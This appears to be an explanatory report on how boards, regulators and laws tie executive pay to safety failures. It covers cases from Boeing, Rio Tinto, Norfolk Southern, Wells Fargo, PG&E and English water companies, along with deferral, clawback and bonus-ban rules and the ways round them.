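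Here the board enforced a goal even though it thought the miss was mostly due to bad luck. But *Boeing denies CEO Calhoun $7 million bonus due to 777X delays*, a Reuters article, reports that in February 2023 the company gave Calhoun restricted stock units worth about $5.3 million, due to vest in 2024 and 2025. They were worth about three-quarters of the original value of the lost award, so they offset much of the loss even if the board did not intend them as a replacement.

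### The door plug and the new bonus plan

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, received no bonus for 2023, but Fortune (2024) put his pay for that year at $32.7 million, including $30 million in share grants. In May 2024, shareholders approved the package in an advisory vote, according to AVweb's *Boeing Shareholders Vote To Pay Calhoun $33 Million*.

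The board also reduced the share awards it was about to grant for 2024. *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (2024), on The Advisors' Blog, quotes the company's explanation that it cut each award by about 22%, matching the fall in the share price since the accident. Calhoun's award fell from $17 million to $13.25 million.

The cut was less of a punishment than it appears. Companies usually set such awards in dollars and divide by the share price to get the number of shares. After a 22% fall in the share price, $17 million would have bought about 28% more shares than before the accident. Reducing the award by 22% gave Calhoun almost exactly the number he would have received without the accident. The board removed a windfall, which some companies neglect to do, but he would lose nothing if the share price recovered.

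The changes to the bonus plan were larger. In 2023, operational measures counted for 25% of the score for each business. For 2024, Boeing raised their weight to 60% for commercial aircraft and said they would cover only safety and quality. They included less rework (correcting faulty work), fewer employee injuries and the delivery of 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023. Delivering these older aircraft may require careful repairs, but it also brings in cash. An opinion column in the NZ Herald (2024) argued that the board was in effect admitting an earlier failure by changing the criteria only after the accident.

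Executives' long-term shares for 2024 to 2026 still depended on cash flow, but Boeing added a safety modifier that could only reduce them. By the end of 2024, the company had to survey whether employees had absorbed its safety system and set limits that would trigger a risk assessment before an aircraft could move along the production line. Finishing both tasks in 2025 would cut the payout by 25%, and finishing later would cancel it. The penalty was unusually large, but it applied to a missed deadline and not to another accident.

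The 60% weight lasted one year. In 2025, under a new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, Boeing adopted a single company-wide score, weighted 80% on financial results and 20% on safety and "execution", which covers progress on aircraft programmes and commitments to customers. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) shows how the score reached 131%. The third column of the table is calculated from the other two.

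| Measure | Weight | Score | Contribution to payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 40% | 190% | 76% |
| Earnings per share | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Revenue | 20% | 200% | 40% |
| Safety and execution | 20% | 75% | 15% |

Ortberg had a target bonus of $3 million and received $3.93 million. With a score of zero for safety and execution, he would still have received $3.48 million, 16% above target.

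The committee set no fixed weights for the items within safety and execution, so outsiders can't tell how much safety contributed to the 75%. Boeing says it met its safety plan's milestones and had an injury rate of 1.54, below its target of 1.6, while delays in certifying new 737 models counted against it. The low score may therefore mostly reflect late aircraft. Some of Boeing's measures, such as rework hours and unfinished jobs on aircraft leaving the factory, are closer to product safety than an injury rate is. Boeing developed these measures with the US aviation regulator.

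The door-plug accident had a much larger effect on long-term pay. Performance shares granted in 2023 required $15.5 billion of cash flow over three years, but Boeing used up $11.8 billion. The company blamed mainly the production slowdown after the accident, a strike in 2024 and trouble with fixed-price contracts. The committee made no adjustment, and the shares paid nothing. Recipients still got 51% of the target value of their long-term pay, because 45% was in restricted stock units and the share price had risen from $214 to $242.

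For 2025, Boeing again replaced performance shares with options, citing the difficulty of setting goals. It brought performance shares back in 2026, but at only 30% of long-term pay, with the other 70% in restricted stock units. Its committee has been strict about old goals, and executives did lose money over the MAX crashes and the door plug failure. Most of the relief they received came through new awards, which increasingly depended on staying at the company.

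### Rio Tinto and Norfolk Southern

Investors forced the board of the mining company Rio Tinto to go further than it had intended. In May 2020, Rio Tinto blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand an iron ore mine. People had used the site for about 46,000 years, and it was sacred to its traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. The company had legal permission, so the usual compliance measures would not have recorded a failure.

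After its review that August, the board cut the pay of three executives but kept them in their jobs. The chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, lost about £2.7 million in bonus and long-term shares. Large Australian pension funds and other investors said these penalties were not enough. In September the company announced that the three would leave, and let them keep other long-term awards that had not yet vested.

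Those shares were worth more than the cut. Iron ore prices had risen, and Jacques's reported pay for 2020 was about £7.2 million, 20% more than the year before. The board had penalised him for the destruction of the site but let him benefit from a commodity price he didn't control. About 61% of votes at the 2021 annual meetings opposed the pay report, but the vote didn't take the shares away from him.

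The railway company Norfolk Southern shows how much can depend on whether a board excludes the cost of an accident. One of its trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, and officials later burned toxic vinyl chloride from its tank cars. The derailment cost the company about $1.1 billion that year. It reported operating income of about $2.9 billion, or about $4.0 billion without those costs. The higher figure helps investors judge the rest of the business, but it would be a poor basis for a bonus because running trains safely is part of a railway's business.

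The reported pay of Norfolk Southern's chief executive, Alan Shaw, rose by 37% in 2023, to $13.4 million. The rise is weaker evidence of a reward for failure than critics suggested, because Shaw became chief executive only in May 2022, so the 2022 figure includes several months in a more junior job. Reported pay also counts share awards at their value on the day the board grants them, whatever they turn out to be worth. To judge whether a board changed the result, shareholders need to know what the formula would have paid.

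### Rules that limit discretion

A board can keep the power to correct unfair results but make it harder to abuse, for example by deciding in advance which events justify an adjustment. According to Boeing's 2026 proxy statement, its committee adjusts financial results only under criteria it approved when it set the goals. But such criteria can be too broad. The grounds Boeing listed in 2020 included management decisions "intended to increase long-term value" that hurt short-term results, which could cover almost any expensive choice. Under a stricter rule, the cost of accidents in the company's own operations would always count in the results.

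The criteria should also apply whether an adjustment raises or lowers pay. In 2025, Boeing's committee removed the effects of selling one business and buying another. This improved free cash flow from minus $1.9 billion to minus $0.5 billion, but it turned earnings of $1.19 a share into a loss of $10.72, and the earnings measure scored zero. A board that excludes the cost of a lawsuit one year should also exclude an insurance payout the next.

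Companies could publish a table showing the payout with and without each adjustment, along with the reasons. In the explosion example, shareholders would see $150,000 beside $1.59 million and could ask what the executive did to earn the difference. The table should also include any special awards from the following two years, because Boeing's unadjusted payouts alone would give an incomplete picture. Option repricing is simpler to control, and Boeing requires a shareholder vote for it.

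A plan could also cap relief. If the committee could restore no more than half of the amount a disaster cut from the bonus, the executive in the example would receive at most $870,000, and the expected penalty for taking a risk would fall by no more than half.

Strict limits may also stop a board from cutting a payout that the formula set too high. Boards could tightly limit increases and keep more freedom to make cuts, although executives would probably ask for higher pay for the added risk. Executives would also have more reason to accept cuts if the board waited for the facts. Boeing's door-plug accident happened in early January, just as the company was about to settle bonuses for the previous year, and a committee deciding within weeks can't know everything an investigation will find.

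## Deferral, cancellation and clawback

A compensation committee usually decides annual bonuses within a few months of the year's end, but the harm from a bad safety decision may take much longer to appear. Capital spending at the Texas City refinery fell sharply during the 1990s, and the explosion happened in 2005. An executive who cut the budget in 1999 would have collected that year's bonus in early 2000 and could have left the company years before the explosion.

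Deferral delays part of the bonus so that the company still holds the money when problems come to light. Malus cancels deferred pay before it vests, and clawback recovers pay the executive has already received, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. Clawback is harder to enforce because the executive may refuse to return the money.

### One bonus over ten years

British bank rules combine all three. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets minimum terms for senior managers and other staff whose decisions could endanger a bank. Under the current PRA Rulebook, a well-paid senior manager must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, over at least four years. On a bonus of £1 million, the deferred part is

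40% × £660,000 + 60% × £340,000 = £468,000

If the bank awards this bonus in March 2027 and applies only the minimum terms, the dates are as follows:

- March 2027: the executive receives £532,000, though any of it paid in shares must be kept for a year.
- March 2028 to March 2031: the other £468,000 vests in four yearly instalments of £117,000. The bank can cancel each one until it vests.
- March 2034: the bank's right to claw back any of the £1 million expires.
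- March 2037: the right expires on this later date if an investigation was under way and the bank extended the period in time.

Suppose the bank discovers in September 2029 that the executive ignored a serious risk. Two instalments have vested, so it can cancel £234,000 but has to ask for the other £766,000 back. If it is still investigating in March 2030, the PRA expects it to freeze the next instalment until it has decided. If the bank had discovered the problem in September 2031 instead, it would have had nothing left from this award to cancel.

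On the same terms, all of the Texas City executive's deferred pay would have vested by early 2004, a year before the explosion, but clawback would have remained possible until early 2007.

### The American rule for listed companies

The law does not require most American companies to defer executives' pay, but since late 2023 those listed on a stock exchange have had to operate a clawback policy. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) explains the requirement, which comes from Rule 10D-1. The rule applies when a company has to restate its published accounts to correct a material error. It also covers smaller errors that would make the current year's accounts materially wrong if they were left alone or corrected only in that year.

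The company must then recover the difference between what executives received and what they would have received under the corrected figures. The executive in the earlier example received $1.59 million, based partly on a financial score of 120%. If corrected accounts lowered that score to 100%, the bonus would fall to $1.35 million and the executive would owe $240,000.

Recovery covers the three completed financial years before the date the company had to prepare the restatement. That date is when the board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that a restatement was necessary, or when a court or regulator ordered one, whichever came first. The SEC added "reasonably should have concluded" so that a board couldn't protect older bonuses by investigating slowly.

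Under Rule 10D-1, nobody has to show that the executive did anything wrong. The SEC reasons that executives should not keep money they would not have received if the accounts had been right, whoever made the mistake. The rule covers all executive officers, including those who have left. An older law applies only if there was misconduct, and it reaches only the chief executive and finance chief.

The board also has little choice about enforcement. The SEC's guide for small companies lists only three exceptions: when paying outsiders to help enforce the policy would cost more than the sum owed, when recovery would break a foreign law that predates the rule, and when it would endanger a retirement plan's tax status. The company may not reimburse the executive for the loss, and an exchange can delist a company that doesn't follow its own policy.

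A safety disaster normally triggers none of this. If a plant explodes in 2027, the company records the cost in its 2027 accounts. Its accounts for 2024 to 2026 remain correct because they reported the profit it made in those years, even if some of that profit came from postponing repairs. The company might have to restate its accounts if it had hidden a liability it already knew about, but the reason would be the false accounts rather than the explosion.

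The rule wouldn't recover a safety bonus based on a falsified injury log either, since an injury rate is not a financial result. It also doesn't cover shares that vest based only on continued service, which made up a large part of Boeing's long-term pay after its accidents.

Accounting clawbacks may push managers towards less visible ways of raising profit. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, studied companies that adopted clawbacks before they had to. Managers then relied less on accounting adjustments and more on changes to the business, such as cutting discretionary spending. The study did not examine safety, but training and maintenance would be easy to cut.

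Companies must publish their clawback policies and disclose any sums that a restatement makes recoverable. In November 2026, the SEC proposed narrowing general executive pay disclosure to focus mainly on the chief executive and finance chief. The existing requirements remain in force while the agency takes comments, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

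### Bank pay in Britain and the EU

Bank regulators use much broader triggers. A British bank should reduce unvested pay if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or if the bank or business unit suffers a material fall in financial performance or a material failure of risk management. The grounds for clawback are the same, except that poor financial performance alone is not enough. A failure of risk management can count even if the bank lost no money. The equivalent in a safety plan would be penalising executives for a serious near miss.

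The PRA also expects banks to consider cutting the pay of people who should have known about a failure and of senior staff who were only indirectly responsible. Staff must promise not to use insurance or financial trades to offset the risk of a pay cut.

EU rules, mainly in the Capital Requirements Directive, are similar in structure. They also cap bonuses at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approve. Britain removed this cap in 2023.

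| | US listed companies | UK banks | EU banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferral | None | 4 years | 4 years, or 5 for top managers of significant banks |
| Main trigger for recovery | Accounting restatement | Misbehaviour, material error or risk failure | Conduct causing significant losses, or unfitness for the job |
| How far back | 3 financial years | 7 years from award, or 10 for senior managers under investigation | No fixed period in the directive |
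| Who decides the amount | Set by the corrected accounts | The bank | The bank |

The American rule is strict but narrow, while the British one is broad but depends on judgement. National Law Review's *UK PRA Clawbacks* drew the same contrast when both rules were still proposals.

British regulators raised the deferral period for senior managers' bonuses to as much as seven years, with nothing vesting before the third year (CMS Law-Now, 2015). In October 2025 they cut it to four years, with the first instalment after one. The table shows how much of a £1 million bonus a bank could still cancel just after each year's instalment, under each set of minimum terms.

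| Date | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 (award) | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| March 2029 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| March 2031 | £360,000 | £0 |
| March 2033 | £120,000 | £0 |

Executives receive a new award each year, and a bank may cancel unvested pay from years unrelated to the failure, so the total at risk is larger than the amount in any single row. For someone awarded £1 million every year, unvested pay just after each award would fall from £3 million under the old rules to £1.17 million under the new ones, a drop of 61%. After the executive left, the unvested amount would shrink each year.

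The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) gives several reasons for the change. In the PRA's analysis, banks discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. The PRA argues that banks can deal with outcomes discovered later by freezing unvested pay during investigations and by cutting any bonus pay they can still reduce, whichever year it was for. It also wanted simpler rules and terms closer to those in other countries, to help British banks compete for staff.

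The timing evidence supports four years over three, but 30% of bad outcomes came to light after four years. Pay also now vests gradually, so much of it can no longer be cancelled by then. If a decision made in mid-2026 came to light as a bad one in mid-2029, the bank could cancel only £234,000 of the 2026 bonus. Large industrial accidents may take longer to appear than bad loans or mis-selling, so a safety plan might need a longer period.

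The regulators also argue that strict bonus rules had encouraged banks to pay more in salary. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) says the change should help reverse that trend. If it does, banks may be able to cut more pay after a failure, even though they hold each bonus for less time.

### Wells Fargo

One of the largest recoveries of executive pay followed a scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo. Employees under pressure to meet sales goals had opened perhaps 2 million accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties.

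That month the board cancelled about $41 million of unvested shares held by John Stumpf, the chief executive, and $19 million held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. In April 2017, after an investigation by the independent directors, the board clawed back about $28 million that Stumpf had received a year earlier and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's stock options. Including cuts to other senior managers' pay, the total came to more than $180 million.

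Only about a fifth of the $135 million taken from Stumpf and Tolstedt was pay they had already received. The rest was unvested shares or unexercised options. Wells Fargo did not restate its accounts over the scandal, so Rule 10D-1 would not have required any of these recoveries. The board acted under its own policies, while Congress and the press watched closely.

### Company policies that cover safety

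Listed companies may adopt clawback policies broader than the SEC's minimum, and a few of these policies cover safety. Boeing's policy lets the board recover incentive pay from an executive who broke a law or company policy in a way that compromised the safety of its products, if this seriously harmed, or could have seriously harmed, the company, its customers or the public. It also covers executives who negligently supervised someone who did so. Boeing does not appear to have announced any recovery under this part of the policy, even after the door-plug accident.

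Rio Tinto cancelled pay from an earlier year after it destroyed the Juukan Gorge rock shelters. About £1 million of the £2.7 million that its chief executive lost came from long-term shares granted in 2016. The harm was to a sacred site, not to anyone's safety, but the case shows that a board can use malus even when the company has kept within the law and its accounts are correct. It is hard to find a clear example of a physical accident leading a company to claw back pay it had already delivered.

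Some companies rely on long vesting periods. ExxonMobil delivers half of an executive's yearly share grant after five years and the other half after ten. If an accident lowers the share price in that time, the executive loses money without any decision by the board, though a rise in the oil price could more than offset the loss.

### Pay that loses value if the company fails

Paying executives in shares rewards them for gambles that could bankrupt the company, because shareholders collect the gains while lenders bear part of the losses. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 million and owes $80 million, so its shares are worth $20 million. A risky project has an even chance of adding $30 million to the company's assets or wiping out $40 million of them.

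| | Before | If it succeeds | If it fails | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $100m | $130m | $60m | $95m |
| Debt | $80m | $80m | $60m | $70m |
| Shares | $20m | $50m | $0 | $25m |

On average, the project loses $5 million but the shares gain $5 million. An executive who owns 1% of the shares expects to gain $50,000. If the company also owes the executive 1% of its debt, the executive expects to lose $100,000 on that debt, so the project is no longer attractive.

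Economists call money that a company owes its executives "inside debt". At American companies this is mostly pensions and deferred pay that the company might not pay in full if it went bankrupt. British banks can also pay bonuses in bonds that lose their value or turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble.

Research on banks broadly supports the theory. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) found that American banks whose chief executives held more inside debt relative to their shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better in the financial crisis. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (Van Bekkum, 2016) also found lower risk at such banks. By contrast, *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executives' wealth was more closely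 tied to the share price.

These studies can't fully separate the effect of the pay from the effect of the kind of bank that offers it. A cautious board may prefer both safe lending and generous pensions, and cautious executives may choose to leave more of their pay with the bank.

Inside debt has a more basic weakness for safety, because it discourages risks that could destroy the company but does little about accidents the company would survive, however many people they killed. If an accident cost the company in the example $15 million, its shares would lose three-quarters of their value, but it would still have $85 million to pay its debts of $80 million, so the executive's pension would be safe. BP paid more than $60 billion over the Deepwater Horizon disaster and did not go bankrupt.

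### Why boards may not get the money back

An executive may have spent the money or put it into a house or family trust, and will usually have paid tax on it. Under Rule 10D-1, the executive owes the pre-tax amount. If the executive who owes $240,000 paid 40% of it in tax, they kept only $144,000 and might not get the other $96,000 back from the tax office, which gives them a strong reason to fight the claim.

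Executives can also dispute that they caused the harm. This hardly matters under Rule 10D-1, because the company can calculate the excess pay from its corrected accounts. No similar calculation exists for an explosion that followed a decade of decisions by several managers. A British bank has to consider how close each person was to the failure and how much responsibility they held, and executives can challenge both judgements in court.

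A board could avoid arguing over which executives were to blame by cancelling a fixed share of every executive's unvested pay whenever an outside investigator finds a serious safety failure. Some executives would lose money over decisions they had no part in. The rule would also give all executives a reason to question their colleagues' decisions, and perhaps to resist the investigation.

Directors may not want to sue someone they appointed and worked with, especially if a trial would reveal what they knew. They are probably more willing when the person deceived them and has since left. McDonald's sued its former chief executive Steve Easterbrook in 2020 for concealing relationships with employees, and he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million the following year.

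These obstacles make malus a stronger deterrent than its size suggests. Suppose a decision raises the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point. If an executive thinks there is a 30% chance that the board would pursue and recover a £1 million bonus, the expected penalty is £3,000. If the company still holds £468,000 and the executive thinks there is a 90% chance that the board would cancel it, the expected penalty is about £4,200.

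Executives may also move to a company that replaces the pay they forfeit by leaving, as Boeing did for its new finance chief. Under British banking rules, a bank that compensates a recruit for pay forfeited elsewhere must be able to reduce or recover that money if the previous bank later finds misconduct, material error or a failure of risk management.

Even executives who stay may ask for higher pay for accepting the risk. An executive who expects a 10% chance of losing £468,000 would want about £47,000 more to break even. A larger bonus on the same terms doesn't weaken the deterrent, because the executive still loses the deferred part after a failure. But if the company adds the money to salary, which it normally can't cancel or claw back, a smaller share of the executive's pay is at risk.

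## Laws that make safety a condition of executive pay

British bank rules make executives wait for their bonuses but let banks decide how much to deduct for each failure. Two other laws tie executive pay more directly to public harm. In California, an electric utility gets valuable protection against wildfire costs if, among other conditions, the state approves its executive pay plan. In England and Wales, a water company that causes serious pollution can't pay its directors a bonus for that year.

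### California's safety certificate

A California utility whose power lines start a fire generally has to compensate the victims even if it wasn't careless. It can pass the cost on to customers only if the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its prices, finds that it acted reasonably. PG&E, the state's largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, two months after its equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

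California responded with *Assembly Bill No. 1054*, which the governor signed in July 2019. It created a Wildfire Fund of about $21 billion, financed by customers and shareholders, to pay the largest claims. It also created a yearly safety certificate for utilities. According to Energy Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ*, the Commission presumes that a utility with a certificate acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise. If the Commission finds that the utility acted unreasonably, the certificate may still limit how much the utility has to repay the fund. The limit doesn't apply if the utility has no valid certificate or consciously disregarded other people's safety, as the law firm Nossaman explains in *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund and Overhauls California's Approach*.

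The law sets the limit at 20% of the shareholders' investment in the utility's power network, counted over three years. Suppose that investment is $20 billion and the Commission decides that $8 billion of fire costs came from unreasonable conduct. The utility would repay $4 billion with a certificate and $8 billion without one. That difference gives a board a much stronger reason to get its pay plan approved than an advisory shareholder vote could.

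To qualify, a utility needs an approved wildfire plan and a board safety committee, among other things. Two of the seven conditions concern pay, and Energy Safety (2023) treats an approved pay structure as meeting both. (Energy Safety is the short name of the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety.)

- The incentive plan must make safety a priority and protect the utility's financial stability, using measurable and enforceable goals for every executive officer.
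- New or amended executive contracts must strictly limit guaranteed cash, make most pay depend on objective results, and hold back a significant part for at least three years.

The regulator publishes guidelines and utilities submit their plans for approval, but the regulator does not set or approve actual salaries. In December 2025, Energy Safety (2025) approved the executive pay structures of PG&E, Southern California Edison, San Diego Gas & Electric and the much smaller Bear Valley Electric. It issued new draft guidelines for public comment in 2026.

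The toughest terms in the law are optional, and a utility can get its certificate without adopting them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a plan may base all incentive pay on safety, and may cancel all of it if the utility causes a catastrophic wildfire that kills someone.

Approval also depends on the plan, not on what happens afterwards. The board still scores executives' performance for the year, and they can do well on the plan's goals while fires increase. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2025 that executive bonuses at Southern California Edison had risen for 2024, although the company's safety record had worsened.

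### PG&E's bonuses

PG&E gives safety far more weight than most companies do. *Chelle Izzi*, a profile of a PG&E executive on the financial data site Fintool, puts safety at 60% of the annual bonus and wildfire measures at 40% of the long-term award. That award is made up entirely of performance shares, so executives don't receive any of it just for staying with the company.

If safety counted for 60% of the bonus, the executive in the earlier example, with a $1.5 million target, would receive $720,000 when the company scored zero on safety and 120% on everything else, compared with $1.62 million if safety counted for only 10%. At the 60% weight, even the maximum score of 200% on everything else would bring the bonus to only $1.2 million, still below the target, so strong profits could no longer make up for complete failure on safety.

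The protection this gives depends on what PG&E counts as safety. Fires started by its equipment, like leaks at a refinery, indicate the risk of a catastrophe better than workers' injuries do, because any fire could spread in dry, windy weather. But a wet year lowers the number of fires even if the executives do nothing.

In August 2019, weeks after the new law took effect, Judge Dennis Montali rejected a bonus plan for 12 of PG&E's most senior executives. The plan could have paid them about $16 million in total, depending largely on safety goals, but PG&E was bankrupt and needed the bankruptcy court's permission. Montali had allowed bonuses for thousands of other employees in April. He saw no justification for spending the company's money on extra incentives for executives to do what they should already be doing.

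The judge's objection applies to all safety bonuses, but it also applies to profit bonuses, since executives are equally supposed to pursue profit. If a board accepted the objection only for safety, its executives would have a financial reason to save money and none to spend it on precautions. The objection is stronger at a bankrupt company, where a bonus may use money that fire victims and other creditors are waiting for.

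American bankruptcy law also sharply restricts payments made only to keep senior executives from leaving. Britain's rules for water companies don't restrict such payments, and several boards have offered them.

### The ban on water bonuses

Private companies supply water and sewerage to most of England as regional monopolies. Public anger over sewage in rivers and over executives' bonuses led Parliament to pass the Water (Special Measures) Act in February 2025. The Act required Ofwat, the regulator that controls water prices, to write a rule banning performance-related pay at companies that fail to meet certain standards. The rule came into force in June 2025 and covered bonuses for the financial year that had ended in March.

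In a letter to a member of Parliament, Beverley (2026), an Ofwat director, set out four tests. Failing any one of them triggers the ban:

- **Consumers:** Ofwat decides that a breach of one of the company's main legal duties deserves a fine, or the company disobeys the order that follows.
- **Environment:** the company causes a "category 1" pollution incident, the most serious kind, or receives one star out of four in the yearly environmental assessment.
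- **Finance:** the company breaches its licence by failing to keep a good enough credit rating.
- **Crime:** a court convicts the company of an offence, with some exceptions.

The rule is a gate imposed by law. The results come from regulators, courts and credit-rating agencies, so companies have little influence over them. In June 2025, for example, the Environment Agency's *Letter to Ofwat regarding water industry category 1 incidents* (2025) gave Ofwat verified figures for the previous year. If a company pays a banned bonus, Ofwat can order it to recover the money and fine it for refusing.

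Six companies triggered the ban for 2024/25. *Ofwat imposes performance-related pay prohibitions* (Mitchell, 2025) explains why each did and how the ban affects its directors.

| Company | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anglian | A category 1 incident | No bonus for the chief executive |
| Southern | A category 1 incident | No bonus for the chief executive or finance chief |
| Thames | Seven category 1 incidents, one star, credit rating | No bonus for the chief executive or former finance chief |
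| United Utilities | A category 1 incident | No annual bonus for the chief executive or finance chief |
| Wessex | Conviction over a sewage leak that killed more than 2,000 fish | Ban covered the finance director, but the company paid no executive bonuses |
| Yorkshire | A category 1 incident, breach of its sewerage duty | Chief executive and finance chief waived their bonuses |

The rule also reduces long-term awards. At United Utilities and Yorkshire, one banned year removes a third of a three-year award.

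Ofwat's *New bonus rule blocks £4m in first year of operation* (2025) reports that the rule blocked more than £4 million in bonuses in its first year. For 2025/26 it blocked more than £6.5 million at nine companies, an average of about £720,000 each. Eastern Eye's *£800,000 retention payments put water companies' bonus ban under fresh scrutiny* lists the companies as Anglian, Northumbrian, Severn Trent, Southern, South West, Thames, Wessex, Yorkshire and Dŵr Cymru (Welsh Water). Seven of the nine bans were for pollution.

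The ban therefore applied again to five of the six companies from the first round, all except United Utilities. This doesn't show that the ban has failed, because the pollution test for 2025/26 used incidents from calendar year 2025, and the rule was in force for only about half of that year.

Ofwat can also stop companies from charging customers for bonuses it considers undeserved, even when the ban doesn't apply. It judged that £2.4 million of the pay for 2024/25 was undeserved. Executives can still keep such bonuses if shareholders pay for them.

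### Ways round the ban

The ban covers only pay that depends on "the meeting of any targets or performance standards". Black (2025), then Ofwat's chief executive, explained to a parliamentary committee in *Thames Water Management Retention Plan and ownership developments* that a retention payment falls under the rule only if it depends on such a target. A company that has just caused serious pollution can therefore pay a director for staying in the job, but not for reducing pollution. This gives boards a reason to remove performance conditions from pay.

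Several boards have offered retention payments. Eastern Eye reports possible awards of up to £800,000 for Anglian's chief executive across 2025 and 2026, £1 million for Thames's finance chief, £1.5 million for Northumbrian's chief executive and up to £1.74 million for United Utilities' chief executive. These total about £5 million, though they cover different periods and some may never be paid. Ofwat said Anglian's arrangement could look like a replacement for the banned bonus, and asked the company to improve how it governs and explains executive pay.

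Other companies have raised salaries. United Utilities raised its chief executive's and finance chief's salaries by 20% in 2025/26, and Severn Trent raised its finance chief's by 22%. Severn Trent said the rise largely reflected wider responsibilities outside its regulated water business.

Some of these payments weaken the ban more than others. Suppose a director could earn a £400,000 bonus. If the board raises the director's salary by £100,000 and leaves the bonus alone, a ban still costs the director £400,000. If the board also cuts the possible bonus to £300,000, a ban costs only £300,000. A retention award that the director expects to receive after a ban weakens it most, because the award could replace the entire bonus.

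Thames Water's retention plan avoided the ban in another way. None of the people who received the first payments, on 30 April 2025, had ever sat on the company's board, so the ban didn't apply. Thames Water told Parliament that it had approved awards totalling 300% of annual salary over two years because managers were handling a very large refinancing under intense scrutiny. The company paused the plan in May 2025 after politicians objected.

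Ofwat has no power over what parent companies pay. Yorkshire Water's chief executive, Nicola Shaw, received £1.3 million from its Jersey-registered parent, Kelda Holdings, according to ISS's *UK utility firms in hot water over pay arrangements*. Bradford Means Business' *Extra pay to Yorkshire Water CEO via offshore company* reports that these payments began in 2023. They therefore didn't start as a response to the ban, but they show how a parent company could pay a director outside it. Yorkshire Water has promised to disclose such payments in future. Ofwat expects a company that triggers the ban to explain what it has done to stop directors getting performance pay from elsewhere.

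A company may also avoid the consumer test by settling. Beverley wrote in March 2026 that a proposed fine for South East Water would trigger the ban for the year in which Ofwat imposed the fine. In July the company agreed to a £30.5 million package for customers instead of the proposed £22.5 million fine (South East Water, *Ofwat undertakings*). Customers probably gained, since most of the money goes to resilience work and smart meters. But a director whose bonus depends on avoiding a fine has a personal reason to prefer a settlement, even an expensive one. The settlement may not protect South East Water's directors, because the company also breached its credit-rating condition, which is a separate test.

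Ofwat had planned to review the rule in 2027 but brought the review forward. Its *Call for evidence* (2026) asks how to stop companies from undermining the ban, with responses due by 10 December 2026. The environment secretary, Angela Eagle, has said she wants any loopholes closed, according to Defra's press release *Water bosses must not be rewarded for failure by another name* (2026).

### How the two laws compare

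| | California's electric utilities | English and Welsh water companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures the result | The utility, on measures the regulator has approved | Regulators, courts and credit-rating agencies |
| What counts as failure | Missing the plan's own goals | Failing any one of four tests |
| What executives lose | Depends on the weight of each measure | All performance pay for the year |
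| What the board decides | Goals, weights and final scores, within the approved structure | Fixed pay, retention awards and bonuses in years without a ban |
| Who is covered | All executive officers | Directors of the regulated company |
| Main weakness | Goals may be too easy or miss the real danger | Boards can replace bonuses with other pay |

Each law addresses a problem the other leaves open. California limits guaranteed cash, at least in new and amended contracts, so a utility would find it harder to respond to a bad year by moving pay into salary. But its regulator relies on boards to choose demanding goals and score them honestly. The British tests are much harder to manipulate, and executives lose the whole bonus without anyone having to persuade the board. A government could combine the two by limiting fixed pay and having an outside agency measure the harm.

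### The companies' objections

Water companies objected to the regulator's involvement in pay before the ban existed. Ofwat's *Protecting customer interest on performance related executive pay* (2023), which dealt with the power over customers' bills, reports their argument that the regulator would be second-guessing independent pay committees and could undermine them. One company suggested meeting Ofwat in advance for approval, which is closer to the Californian system. Ofwat replied that companies remained responsible for setting pay and that their committees had an important role. The ban has since removed part of that role, because a committee can no longer approve a bonus after a failure, even if it thinks the directors performed well.

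Companies also argue that they need competitive pay to recruit and keep good managers. This argument is most convincing for a company in trouble, which needs able people but is also the most likely to trigger the ban. Thames used a similar argument for its retention plan. The government replies that executives should not profit while rivers are polluted and customers are let down. That is a reason to withhold a reward for failure, but a failing company may still need to offer more fixed pay to hire someone better. If so, the ban may raise the cost of replacing the people responsible.

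Another complaint is that directors can lose pay over things they didn't control, such as a pipe that failed because their predecessors neglected it. Black replied that board members are ultimately accountable for the whole company and have the most power to change it. The rule also makes some allowance for new arrivals. The ban did not cover Wessex's chief executive, who was not in the job when the sewage leak happened in 2018, or Anglian's finance chief, who joined after the pollution incident there.

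The rule has the same effect whether a company has one serious incident or several. United Utilities had one in 2024 and Thames had seven, but the effect on that year's bonuses was the same. If incidents happen independently, the earlier formula for clean years also gives the chance that a company avoids a ban.

Directors of the worst polluters have the least to gain from a partial improvement. A company that halves its average from one incident a year to 0.5 lowers its chance of a ban from 63% to 39%, which is worth about £95,000 a year to a director with a possible £400,000 bonus. A company that halves its average from seven incidents to 3.5 prevents seven times as many, but its chance of a ban falls only from 99.9% to 97%, which is worth about £12,000 to a director with the same possible bonus.

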